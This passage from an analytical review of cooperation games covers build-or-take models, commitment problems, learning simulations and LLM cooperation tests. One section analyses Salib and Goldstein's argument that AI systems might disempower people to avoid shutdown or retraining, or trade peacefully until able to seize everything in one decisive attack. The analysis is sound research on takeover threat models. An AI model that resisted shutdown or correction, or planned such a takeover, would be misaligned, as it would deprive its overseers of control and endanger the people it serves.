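| Profits in that period | Dividends of 5–28% of capital | 20–80% of capital at two mills, 1876–1878 | 25–44% of sales at several mines |
| Technical progress | Labour per yard of cloth fell 48%, 1819–1835 | Price of steel rail, minus the pig iron in it, fell 78% | Steady gains in fuel efficiency |
| What changed at the end | Power looms had replaced hand looms | Steel made up over half of all rail | Cheaper mines opened elsewhere |

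In all three cases, firms shared knowledge while they were making good profits, so profitability alone can't explain why sharing ended. In weaving, machine makers' margins fell as sharing ended.

The steel mills shared knowledge under formal rules as well as among friends. Firms that licensed the main patents had to open their plants to the others, and their leading engineers met regularly. In 1877 the existing mills formed a new patent pool and stopped seeking new members. This fits the competitive explanation only roughly, because iron rail and other alternatives still had 43 per cent of the market. The mills had also tried to set production quotas two years earlier, so they may simply have wanted to keep out competitors.

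Firms kept innovating after they stopped sharing. Loom patents increased sharply in the mid-1830s, and steelmaking continued to improve after 1877. This counts against the simplest reading of Curello's model, in which people improve a technology less because they are busy using it. It fits better with the broader reading, in which they switch to private research.

The Boston Manufacturing Company did face a choice much like the one in the model. It made cloth and also had a machine shop that built looms. It earned $35 on each loom it sold, but a loom in its own mill brought in over $200 a year. In 1823 it stopped selling machines except to closely related firms, because its machine shop had become too valuable to use for outside customers. But its chief mechanic, Paul Moody, kept inventing, and his later improvements to how power was transmitted within the mill spread quickly through the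 industry without patents.

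## When a larger prize makes taking more attractive than building

The four labs stop improving their technology because they would rather use it, but they have no reason to fight over it, since each gets the full benefit. By contrast, one partner can gain money, customers or influence at another's expense. The members of a campaign group, for example, can look for new donors or argue over how to spend the donations they already have. The more money the group has, the more its members can gain by arguing.

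### Building or taking

*When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two partners who own shares s and 1 − s of a pie of size π. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to build or to take. Each partner who builds permanently adds a fixed amount ω to the pie. A partner who takes while the other builds gains a share κ from the other. If both take, their efforts cancel out and nothing changes. Each round, the partners earn their shares of the pie, and the game has no last round.

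Suppose the other partner builds. A partner who also builds gets s(π + 2ω) in that round, and one who takes gets (s + κ)(π + ω). Building therefore brings more when

π < sω/κ − ω.

If the other partner takes, building yields (s − κ)(π + ω) and taking yields sπ, which leads to the same condition. One more unit of building always brings in sω, but the income from taking grows with the pie.

With equal shares, κ = 1/8 and ω = 1, partners switch from building to taking when the pie reaches 3. The table shows one partner's income for the round with pies below and above that size.

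| | Pie of 2.5 | Pie of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Take while the other builds | 2.19 | 3.44 |
| Build while the other takes | 1.31 | 2.06 |
| Both take | 1.25 | 2.25 |

When the pie is 2.5, both partners build, and it grows to 4.5. They then face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 3.25 if both kept building, but taking is now the dominant strategy, so both take, the pie stops growing, and each gets 2.25 in every later round.

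### Why patience doesn't help

In an ordinary repeated game with the payoffs in the right-hand column, a discount factor of 0.16 would be enough for Friedman's punishment to keep the partners cooperating. But Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that in their game no discount factor is high enough to keep the partners building beyond the switching point.

In the ordinary game, a free-rider gains once and loses in every later round. Here, a partner who has raised their share to 5/8 can defend it by taking in every later round, and nobody can make the pie smaller, so even the harshest punishment leaves them with 5/8 of the current pie forever. Dutta's folk theorem doesn't apply, for the same reason it doesn't apply to a permanent shared stock.

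The gain from taking grows with the pie, while future building adds the same amount whatever the pie's size. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a pie of size π, building together forever is worth 5π + 100 to each partner. Taking now is worth at least 6.25π + 6.25, so the partners can't keep building together once the pie passes 75. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 795.

More patient partners have a higher limit, but any limit is enough for backward induction to start. Just below it, the partners know that nobody will build after this round. Each therefore compares getting s(π + 2ω) with getting (s + κ)(π + ω) in every round from now on. Patience raises the value of both options in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the partners take. The same reasoning applies at each smaller size, down to 3. Below 3 it stops, because building brings an immediate gain. This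 is why the partners build at first, whereas selfish players in the centipede game take at once.

Unequal partners stop building at different times, because the switching point rises with a partner's share. With a pie of 3.5, equal partners would never build. But if one partner owns 7/8 of it, that partner builds for two rounds while the other takes, and the pie grows to 5.5. The larger partner's share falls to 5/8, but their income rises from 3.06 to 3.44, while the smaller partner's income rises from 0.44 to 2.06. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson described this tendency of small members to exploit large ones.

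Rules that make taking harder also help. If a partner can gain only 1/16 of the pie by taking, equal partners build until the pie reaches 7 instead of 3.

### Conflict in growing organizations and markets

Delgado-Vega and Lee describe several cases that fit their model. In 1961, new resources from the Kennedy administration set off a serious conflict within the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil-rights group whose members disagreed about its direction. Between 1914 and 1940, when the cigarette market was growing quickly, most cigarette advertising increased demand for all the firms, but by the 1960s firms were using it to win customers from each other. American law makes producers in some industries pay for advertising that benefits the whole industry. Small firms in these industries tend to complain while large ones seem content, as one would expect if small partners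 stop building first.

The advertising examples have another possible explanation. American fast-food chains turned to attacking each other in the early 1980s, when their market was growing slowly. If there were few new customers left to find, building had become less productive, and the chains would have switched even if the prize had stayed the same size.

Poverty can also make conflict more harmful to growth. In *Social Conflict and Growth* (1996), Jess Benhabib and Aldo Rustichini model social groups that compete over the distribution of income. They show that lower wealth can slow growth and even lead to stagnation, because people invest less if they expect others to claim the proceeds.

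### When the pie grows in proportion to its size

In Delgado-Vega and Lee's main model, a builder adds the same amount to a large pie as to a small one. The result can be very different if the pie grows by a percentage, as wealth does in the carry-over game. Suppose it grows at rate g when both partners build and at half that rate when only one does. For each unit of the current pie, a partner's options are worth:

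- building together for good: s(1 + g)/(1 − δ(1 + g))
- taking now and defending the larger share: (s + κ)(1 + g/2)/(1 − δ)

The size of the pie has dropped out. If the partners have reason to build at one size, they have the same reason at every size, so there is no limit from which to reason backwards. Patience matters again, as these figures for equal partners with κ = 1/8 show:

| Growth when both build | Value of building, δ = 0.9 | Value of taking, δ = 0.9 | Discount factor needed to keep building |
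|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.55 | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 9.55 | 6.41 | 0.78 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation requires growth of about 2.1 per cent or more, so it holds at 5 per cent and fails at 1 per cent.

Delgado-Vega and Lee reach a similar conclusion when they relax their assumptions. Growth still halts if the pie grows at a low percentage rate, but partners may be able to keep building at a higher one. They defend fixed amounts as the more realistic assumption, citing Bloom and colleagues on how progress becomes harder over time. Which assumption is better probably depends on the case. A campaign group that finds ten new donors a month grows by a fixed amount, while one whose donors each recruit others may grow by a percentage, at least for a while.

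The partners can also keep building if taking becomes harder quickly enough as the pie grows. Suppose a partner can take a share of 1/√π, where π is the size of the pie. A partner can then take a tenth of a pie of 100, or 10 units, and a hundredth of a pie of 10,000, or 100 units. The share has shrunk, but the amount a partner can take has grown tenfold. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that growth halts in this case too.

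The result is more fragile if the pie shrinks when both partners take, because the threat of conflict is then a harsher punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9 and κ = 1/8, the proof covers damage of up to about 1.4 per cent per round. If conflict does much more damage, Dutta's folk theorem can apply, and sufficiently patient partners may keep building. Many real conflicts do enough damage for this to matter.

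### Partners who grow stronger

In this model, both partners are always equally good at taking. In practice, cooperation may make one of them stronger. A firm that teaches a supplier its methods may create a competitor, and a country that trades with a rival may help pay for the rival's army. The stronger partner can promise to keep cooperating, but will later have less reason to do so.

The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this problem in 1995 as one reason states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has the advantage, even if its rival would prefer to keep the peace by making concessions later. In 2006, Robert Powell argued that large and rapid shifts in power underlie many such conflicts.

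An invented example shows why the size of the shift matters. Two partners divide an income of 100 in each of two rounds. If they fight, the winner gets all the income from then on, but the fight destroys a fifth of it. Partner A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight in round 1, so fighting then would give A an expected income of 0.9 × 160 = 144 over the two rounds.

If they keep the peace, A can get at most the full 100 in round 1. In round 2, its partner B won't accept less than B could expect from fighting. If A's chance of winning has fallen to 20 per cent by then, B can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64, which leaves A with at most 36. Peace therefore gives A at most 136 in total, less than the 144 it can expect from attacking in round 1, so A attacks.

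| Change between the rounds | A's chance of winning in round 2 | Income in round 2 if they keep the peace | Most that A can get from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift in power | 60% | 100 | 168 |
| Large shift in power | 20% | 100 | 136 |
| Large shift, with growth | 20% | 150 | 154 |
| Even larger shift, with growth | 10% | 150 | 142 |

B would be willing to promise A 50 in round 2 to prevent the attack, and both would be better off if B kept the promise. But when round 2 came, B would have no reason to give A more than 36.

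Growth can solve this problem, because A gets a smaller share of a larger income. In the third row, cooperation raises the income in round 2 by half, and A prefers peace. In the last row, the same cooperation also makes B even stronger, and A attacks despite the growth. So even when both partners gain from cooperating, peace lasts only if the total grows fast enough to make up for the weaker position of the partner who is falling behind.

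### Trade with advanced AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that gains from trade could prevent violent conflict between people and advanced AI systems. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what others will do, and have goals that people don't want them to pursue. Under current law, the company that made such a system would own it. The company would want to switch it off or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving its goals. The system would therefore have a reason to disempower people first, and people would have a reason to act before it did.

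Salib and Goldstein treat people as one player and AI systems as another, with the same payoffs for each:

| | The other side attacks | The other side doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Don't attack | 0 | 3,000 |

For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and repeating it can't help because a successful attack leaves the loser unable to respond.

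A law against switching off AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. It would benefit AI systems only at people's expense, so people may later repeal it. There may also be too little to share. Suppose people exploit an AI system but treat it well enough that it doesn't rebel. They must get more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave it alone, and the system must get more than 1,000, or it would attack. If attacking a passive opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to meet both requirements.

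Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. The two sides can't make an enforceable contract not to attack each other, because the courts might not survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing power. If each side gains 3 from every deal, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

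If both sides expect the deals to continue, trading is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, since neither side wants to be peaceful while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by showing AI systems that people intend to trade.

The evidence offered for this argument is about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, though, each side could expect to keep needing the other. It is less clear whether people and AI systems could expect the same.

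### How patient the two sides must be

The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. But more deals cannot always make up for discounting, because a gain of 3 per deal is never worth more than 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next. If δ is 0.999, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000.

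The deals are worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor per deal is above 0.9994. This is less demanding if the two sides trade often. With one deal a day, it corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.80 a year. If they traded only once a year, they would need extraordinary patience and near certainty that trade will continue.

Salib and Goldstein also keep the prize for attacking at 5,000, however rich the two sides become. With a discount factor of 0.9995, future deals are always worth 6,000. If both sides save what they earn and an attacker can seize the other's savings, the prize rises by 3 with each deal and exceeds 6,000 after 334 deals. Both sides can foresee this, so by backward induction they attack at the start.

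In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, the gains from further cooperation are fixed while the prize grows. Peace is more likely if the gains from each deal grow as fast as the two sides' wealth, or if a war would destroy most of what they have saved. Savings held as knowledge or skills may also be harder to seize than land or computers.

### What people would still have to offer

AI systems gain from trading with people only if people can provide something useful. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems may eventually do every job more efficiently than people, but argue that people could still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that people would give up less by doing those jobs than an AI system would.

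In one example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but she comes out $200 ahead by hiring the accountant and spending the half hour on legal work. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines so it could use all its chips for something more valuable.

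This works only if people don't use up what the AI system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system limited by energy would do better to seize the power supply. They add that a very capable system might remove this limit, for instance by helping to develop fusion power.

Comparative advantage can ensure that trade brings some gain, but the gain must also outweigh the prize for taking. If the gain starts at 3 and shrinks by 1 per cent with each deal, all future deals together are worth at most 300, even to a perfectly patient AI system. Salib and Goldstein expect the gain to grow instead, because the time and computing power that human work saves would become more valuable as AI systems improved. But the same improvement could also raise the prize, by making the land and energy that people use more valuable to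 AI systems.

### A single decisive attack

An AI system could also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to take everything at once. Salib and Goldstein reply that attacking would still bring losses. If a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both sides do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that. People who were about to lose might also destroy resources to keep them from the winner. An AI system could ignore these losses only if it was almost certain of winning quickly and with little destruction.

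People's position can still worsen despite these costs. If the AI system's chance of winning rises from 50 to 95 per cent, it can expect to get 76 per cent of the resources by fighting. The most that people can keep without a war then falls from 60 to 24 per cent. Peace is still possible, but people who foresee this decline have a reason to attack early.

Salib and Goldstein recognize this danger when they argue against relying on a ban on switching AI systems off. They think trade avoids it because both sides gain, but in the last row of the earlier table, A attacks even though cooperation increases the total. Their other proposals address the danger more directly. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. They would also let AI systems keep property rights only if they don't use their wealth to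 become more dangerous. A system with property would have something to lose, so the threat of penalties could deter it.

These limits would slow the shift in power if people could enforce them. Enforcement becomes harder as AI systems grow stronger, so people would probably have to set up effective monitoring early.

### AI systems that trade with each other

Salib and Goldstein's model has only one AI player. They think this may be realistic, because copies of one system could share goals and act together. If there are several AI systems with different goals, they can also trade with each other, and people then matter to them only for what people add to that trade.

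Suppose an AI system that gains 3 from a deal with people could gain 2.9 from a similar deal with another AI system. If it can make only one deal at a time, keeping people as trading partners is worth 0.1 per deal. That benefit would take 50,000 deals to add up to 5,000, instead of 1,667. People would be in a stronger position if they could do work that AI systems were unwilling to do for each other, as in the example of the scarce chips.

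AI systems with different goals would also need property rights in order to trade with each other. If they took everything from people, each might worry about losing its own property next. That could give them a reason to protect people's property even when people had little to offer.

A legal system can protect some groups and not others. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their property. Other merchants kept trading. The persecution did hurt trade, because creditors couldn't recover loans to imprisoned merchants and foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal, but this damage didn't protect the victims.

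## When agents learn or are selected in a game that cooperation improves

The players in these models work out in advance what the others will do, but animals, simple computer programs and many people try things and repeat whatever worked, or copy someone who is doing better. Players like these can miss an equilibrium that would suit them all, so showing that cooperation could last doesn't show that they will find it.

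### A game with a rich and a poor state

Researchers often study this with the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up some of their own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Suppose cooperating always takes 1 from a player's own payoff and gives the other player 2 in the game's rich state or 1.2 in its poor state. The next round is rich if both players cooperate and poor if either defects.

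Now suppose that both players cooperate in the rich state and defect in the poor one. Each then gets 2 − 1 = 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 2 once. The next round is poor, so both players defect, which keeps every later round poor, and neither player gets anything more. Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5.

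Neither player has to remember who did what, because the environment triggers the punishment. The result is a Markov equilibrium with cooperation, which the standard repeated game doesn't have. But players who remember past moves would need the same discount factor to cooperate if the benefit were always 2 and they used Friedman's punishment. The size of the benefit in the poor state doesn't matter, because that state serves only as a signal to stop cooperating. A signal that had no effect on the benefit would work just as well.

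If the poor state is bad enough, the prospect of moving there can deter defection without any punishment from the other player. Suppose the benefits are 5 and 2, and both players cooperate in both states. A player who defects saves 1 now, but in the next round each player gets 1 instead of 4 before they return to the rich state. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 3δ is at least 1. Players who cooperate in both states also recover from mistakes, whereas players who cooperate only in the rich state never do. Cooperating in both states works only if the benefit falls by more than the 1 that a defector saves, so it wouldn't work with benefits of 2 and 1.2.

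### Learning by trial and error

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive both conditions and test whether simulated agents learn to cooperate. The agents use a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one estimates the value of cooperating and of defecting in each state, four numbers in all. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, and it updates its estimates after every batch of 64 interactions.

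The agents had a discount factor of 0.999, and their initial estimates favoured defection in both states. They chose entirely at random at first and 1 per cent of the time by the end. In 100 runs with benefits of 5 and 2, they consistently learned to cooperate in both states. Cooperating only in the rich state was less robust, because one random defection is enough to trap both agents in the poor state.

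Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose each member of a group can put one token into a pot, which is multiplied by 2.8 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor one and then split equally. The chance of falling into the poor state equals the share of members who keep their token, and the group returns to the rich state only if everyone contributes. In a group of four, a free-rider gains 1 − 2.8/4 = 0.3 tokens but adds a one-in-four chance of losing 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 tokens in the next round, an expected loss of 0.4. In a group of five, the gain is 0.44 and the expected loss is 0.32, so even very patient members will free-ride. In simulations with 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

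Mutual defection is also stable in these games, since an agent that cooperates alone does worse than if it had defected. The agents escape it only because their experience is noisy. Geng and colleagues show this in a simpler game where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. Agents that learned from small batches soon moved from defection to cooperation, while those that averaged over large batches kept defecting. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) likewise finds that agents recover more easily from a collapse in cooperation if they keep trying new things. It also finds that a changing environment can sustain cooperation without restoring it after a collapse.

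### Copying successful players

In evolutionary models, successful strategies spread through a population because other players copy them. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) simulated 100 players who each play a long repeated game with every other player. From time to time, one player compares its payoff with another's and may adopt that player's strategy. New strategies also appear at random. A strategy can depend on the current state and on what both players did in the last round, and players make the wrong move one time in a thousand.

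When the benefit could be 2 or 1.2, the population moved quickly towards full cooperation. It did not cooperate much when the benefit was always 1.2, or even always 2. The reason is a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. If one of two such players defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. The table compares the first defector's payoff over these three rounds with the payoff from three rounds of cooperation.

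| | Cooperate three times | Defect once |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit always 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Benefit always 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Benefit 2 after mutual cooperation, otherwise 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A defector just breaks even if the benefit is always 2, but if the benefit can change, the defector loses a round of cooperation and then has to start again in the poor state. The difference in cooperation was greatest when the benefit in the rich state was between about 1.5 and 2.5. If the benefit is much higher than that, players cooperate even when it never changes.

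Hilbe and colleagues also varied how quickly a public goods game deteriorates. Four players contribute to a pot that is multiplied by 1.6 as long as everyone contributes, and by less after somebody has free-ridden:

| Effect of free-riding on the multiplier | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Falls to the lowest level at once | 90% |
| Falls gradually with each free-rider | 77% |
| Falls only after several players free-ride | 68% |
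| None (always 1.6) | 15% |

The players in the last row always have the best version of the game, and they cooperate least. When the game changes, the multiplier never exceeds 1.6. Players in those games cooperate more because they have something to lose, so these results are stronger evidence about the effect of possible decline than about the effect of possible growth.

Making recovery too easy can also lower payoffs. In a two-player version with benefits of 1.9 and 1.4, players earned most when mutual cooperation in the poor state restored the rich one only some of the time. In another version, a defection could end the game. A small risk of this raised payoffs, but with a larger risk, players lost too much from mistakes.

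Players may not know which state they are in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that could see the state with populations that couldn't. Seeing it usually helped cooperation. In one game, the benefit of cooperation was 1.8 in the rich state and 1.3 in the poor state, and the poor state lasted one round whatever the players did. Players who could see the state mostly cooperated. Those who couldn't see it mostly defected, because they could not make their punishment last long enough. But when players could leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperated, those who couldn't see the state cooperated slightly more. Players who can see the state have many more strategies available, and some of these can replace win-stay, lose-shift by chance and then allow defectors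 to spread.

All of these results depend on repeated play. Hilbe and colleagues show that if players meet only once and cooperators do worse than defectors in every state, cooperators die out even when the environment changes. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

### When neighbours compete

Players who can't respond to each other may still cooperate if they interact only with their neighbours, because cooperators then tend to meet other cooperators. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Game Transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) studies large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Each player either always cooperates or always defects. When a player dies, the neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and those with higher payoffs have a slightly better chance.

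In an unchanging donation game, evolution favours cooperation only if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the number of neighbours, k. If only pairs who both cooperate get the higher benefit, the ratio needs to exceed

k − (k − 1)/2 × (difference between the benefits)/cost.

With 100 neighbours, a cost of 1 and a difference of 1, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. A fall in the benefit from 51 to 50 is proportionally small, but it equals the whole cost of cooperating.

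The two kinds of model differ in which changes of state matter. For Hilbe's players, it matters that mutual defection leads to the poor state, while the state after a one-sided defection makes no difference. After a one-sided defection they both defect, so they get nothing in either state. After a mutual defection they return to cooperation, and the state then affects what they earn. For Su's players, it matters instead that one-sided defection leads to the poor state. These players don't respond to defection, so two defectors go on defecting and get nothing in either state, while a defector with a cooperative neighbour keeps collecting the benefit, which is lower in the poor state.

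A changing game can also make cooperation harder. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to irregular networks and to two other games. In its public goods game, two players share equally the benefits they produce. In the snowdrift game, both players get the full benefit if at least one cooperates, and two cooperators split the cost, like drivers who clear a blocked road together.

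The table shows how large the benefit must be, relative to the cost, for cooperation to spread more easily than it would by chance. In the changing games, the two benefits differ by the cost.

| Network | Game | Threshold, unchanging game | Threshold, changing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many triangles that share one member | Donation | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| | Snowdrift | 1.13 | 1.52 |
| Two large stars joined at their centres | Donation | 2.5 | 1.92 |
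| | Snowdrift | 0.89 | 1.07 |

The threshold also rises in the public goods game. One can see why from what happens when a cooperator meets a defector. Suppose the cost is 1 and the benefit falls from 1.8 to 1.2:

| | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | stays at −1 | falls from 1.8 to 1.2 |
| Public goods game | falls from −0.1 to −0.4 | falls from 0.9 to 0.6 |
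| Snowdrift game | falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | falls from 1.8 to 1.2 |

In the donation game, cooperators get nothing from their own contribution, so when a cooperator meets a defector, only the defector loses if the benefit falls. In the other two games, both lose equally. This equal loss is bad for cooperation when cooperators are rare, because they mostly meet defectors, while most defectors seldom meet a cooperator. If the poor state instead makes cooperators give up more to cooperate, only they are hurt, and Zhang and colleagues find that this hinders cooperation in the donation game too.

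Zhang and colleagues' public goods result seems to contradict Hilbe's, where the changing game greatly increased cooperation. A likely reason is that Hilbe's players can stop cooperating with a free-rider and Zhang's cannot. Selection strength is a less likely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues derive their result for weak selection, where payoffs have only a small influence on who reproduces, but report the same pattern in simulations with strong selection. The effect of a changing environment therefore depends on whether players can respond to each other and whether contributors share in the benefits they create.

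### A critical mass of contributors

Returns can also depend on how many people take part in the same round. In the earlier example with four players, the multiplier equals the number who contribute their 20 tokens. One player's earnings are then:

| Others who contribute | Contribute | Keep | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
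| 3 | 80 | 65 | 15 |

A player does better to contribute once two others do. If players adjust one at a time, a group of four with two contributors can end up with everyone contributing or no one, depending on who moves first. If a contributor drops out first, the other will soon follow. If a non-contributor joins first, the remaining player has even more reason to join.

Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, give a general formula for a multiplier that rises evenly from r₁ with one contributor to rₙ when all n members contribute. Contributing pays once the number of others who contribute exceeds

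(n − 1)(n − r₁) / 2(rₙ − r₁),

which is 1.5 in the example. In a large population that forms groups of four at random and copies successful players, contributing spreads if more than half of the players already contribute. If the multiplier at full contribution were 5 instead of 4, 37.5 per cent would be enough. If it were 3, contributing would spread only above 75 per cent.

Copying others and learning from experience can lead to opposite results. When three of the four players contribute, each contributor has 45 tokens and the free-rider has 65. A free-rider who tried contributing would get 80 and might continue. But a contributor who copied the richest member of the group would stop contributing. In a large population, contributors can still earn more on average because they are in successful groups more often. Hauert and McAvoy show that this advantage disappears if the whole population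 plays in a single group. Contributing then can't spread by imitation, even when each free-rider would gain by switching.

The multiplier needn't rise evenly. A campaign might achieve almost nothing until everyone joins, or most of what it can achieve with the first few members. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, find that such differences don't affect which strategy is more common in the long run. Only the multiplier at full contribution matters. If groups of n form at random in a population of N, contributors have the advantage when this multiplier exceeds

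(N − 1)n / (N − n),

or about 5.2 for groups of five in a population of 100.

The proof sums the difference between the average earnings of contributors and free-riders over every mix of the population, from a single contributor to a single free-rider. A group containing both types gives them the same return, and these returns cancel out over all the mixes. In a group where everyone contributes, no free-rider shares the return, so this is the only return left in the sum. Simulations in which the multiplier grew in three different ways agreed with the formula. In one of them, the multiplier stayed at only 1.1 until all five members contributed.

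The result applies to populations where payoffs have little influence on whom people copy and new strategies are rare, so the advantage it describes can be small. At the selection strength used in the simulations, the formula predicts 54 per cent contributors for a multiplier of 6 at full contribution, and 44 per cent for a multiplier of 4. A population in this model repeatedly switches between almost no contributors and almost only contributors, and the result gives the share of time it spends in each state. Whether a particular group starts cooperating still depends on the returns when only some members contribute. In the groups of four with a multiplier of 5 at full contribution, the critical share falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent if a lone contributor gets a multiplier of 3 instead of 1.

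### When success makes defection more rewarding

Cooperation can also undermine itself. In a speculative bubble, for instance, the more people hold on to an asset, the more each can gain by selling early. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which payoffs depend on the share of players who cooperate.

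Suppose cooperating brings 1 more than defecting when nobody cooperates and 1 less when everybody does, and the difference changes linearly in between. The share of cooperators then rises when it is below one half, because cooperators do better than defectors, and falls when it is above one half, because they do worse. The population therefore settles at 50 per cent cooperation from any mixed starting point. If the payoffs change in the opposite direction, so that cooperation becomes more attractive as it spreads, one half becomes a tipping point, and the population ends up with either full cooperation or none.

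In the previous section's model of building and taking, where the prize never shrinks, a larger prize ended cooperation entirely. In Quetti's model, by contrast, the temptation to defect falls again as soon as cooperation declines.

Quetti and colleagues find that when payoffs respond to cooperation with a long enough delay, the share of cooperators keeps oscillating. While the share is rising, players still receive payoffs set when cooperation was rarer, so it keeps rising past one half. It then falls too far for the same reason.

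They also show that predictions based only on the current payoffs can be wrong, because the payoffs change as cooperation spreads. In one example that fits their model, the population settles at 31 per cent cooperation. There, a player who meets a cooperator gets 1 by cooperating and 0.62 by defecting, while one who meets a defector gets −0.17 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If these payoffs were fixed, the population would end up with either everyone or no one cooperating. It stays at 31 per cent because any increase in cooperation makes defecting more attractive.

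### From simple learners to trained AI systems

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, but the agents in these simulations are very simple and play one game repeatedly. A language model has usually been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma before it plays, and its developers train it on many other tasks. When researchers test it in a cooperation game, it can respond to earlier rounds, but it usually isn't being trained as it plays. The imitation models are even less like language model training, because imitation acts on many systems rather than on one. They would fit a market in which users drop AI systems that earn less and developers copy those that earn more.

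The simulations therefore can't predict how much a particular AI system will cooperate. They do show that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without any reward for kindness, if defection soon makes the game worse for them and they care enough about later rewards.

The researcher sets the agents' discount factor, which is how much they value later rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that if agents defect with a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperate with one of 0.6, the experiment may only have found the game's threshold of 0.5. That result is little evidence about the learning method. A language model that reads a game's rules in a prompt has no discount factor set for the game's rounds, so researchers would have to infer from its choices how much it values later rewards.

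Agents can also cooperate because they have learned badly. Geng and colleagues describe two identical agents that have no memory of earlier rounds and play a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. If the agents start with optimistic estimates and choose at random only 1 per cent of the time, they cooperate more often than they defect, because they rarely try defecting and misjudge its value. The effect disappears if they choose at random more than about 29 per cent of the time. An AI system that cooperates for this reason might stop cooperating if it explored more.

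These games also leave out the growing temptation to defect when earnings carry over. In the donation game, a defector saves the same cost of 1 in the rich state as in the poor one. An agent that has learned to cooperate in a two-state game has never had to turn down a growing gain from defecting, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once a partnership has become rich.

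## What standard tests of AI agents measure

To test a language model in a cooperation game, researchers describe the rules in a prompt and ask for a choice. If the game has several rounds, they add the results of each round to the prompt and ask again. A program converts the replies into moves and payoffs, which the researchers compare with an equilibrium or with what people do.

In Affonso's study of 38 games, models choose between letters such as J and F. Affonso varies the letters and their order so a model can't simply favour the word "cooperate" or the first option. The prompt gives the total number of rounds.

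Some researchers tell the model to maximise its own points, and others set no goal. In the first case, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma played once is the right answer, and a model that cooperates has misunderstood or ignored the instruction. The model's choice is better evidence of its own inclinations when no goal is set, so cooperation rates from the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable.

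### Rules that support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms, which are rule changes that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. It tests six models, each told to maximise its own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both get the lower price, but whoever named the higher one pays $2 to the other, so each wants to name a slightly lower price than the other until both reach $2.

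The mechanisms worked as follows:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
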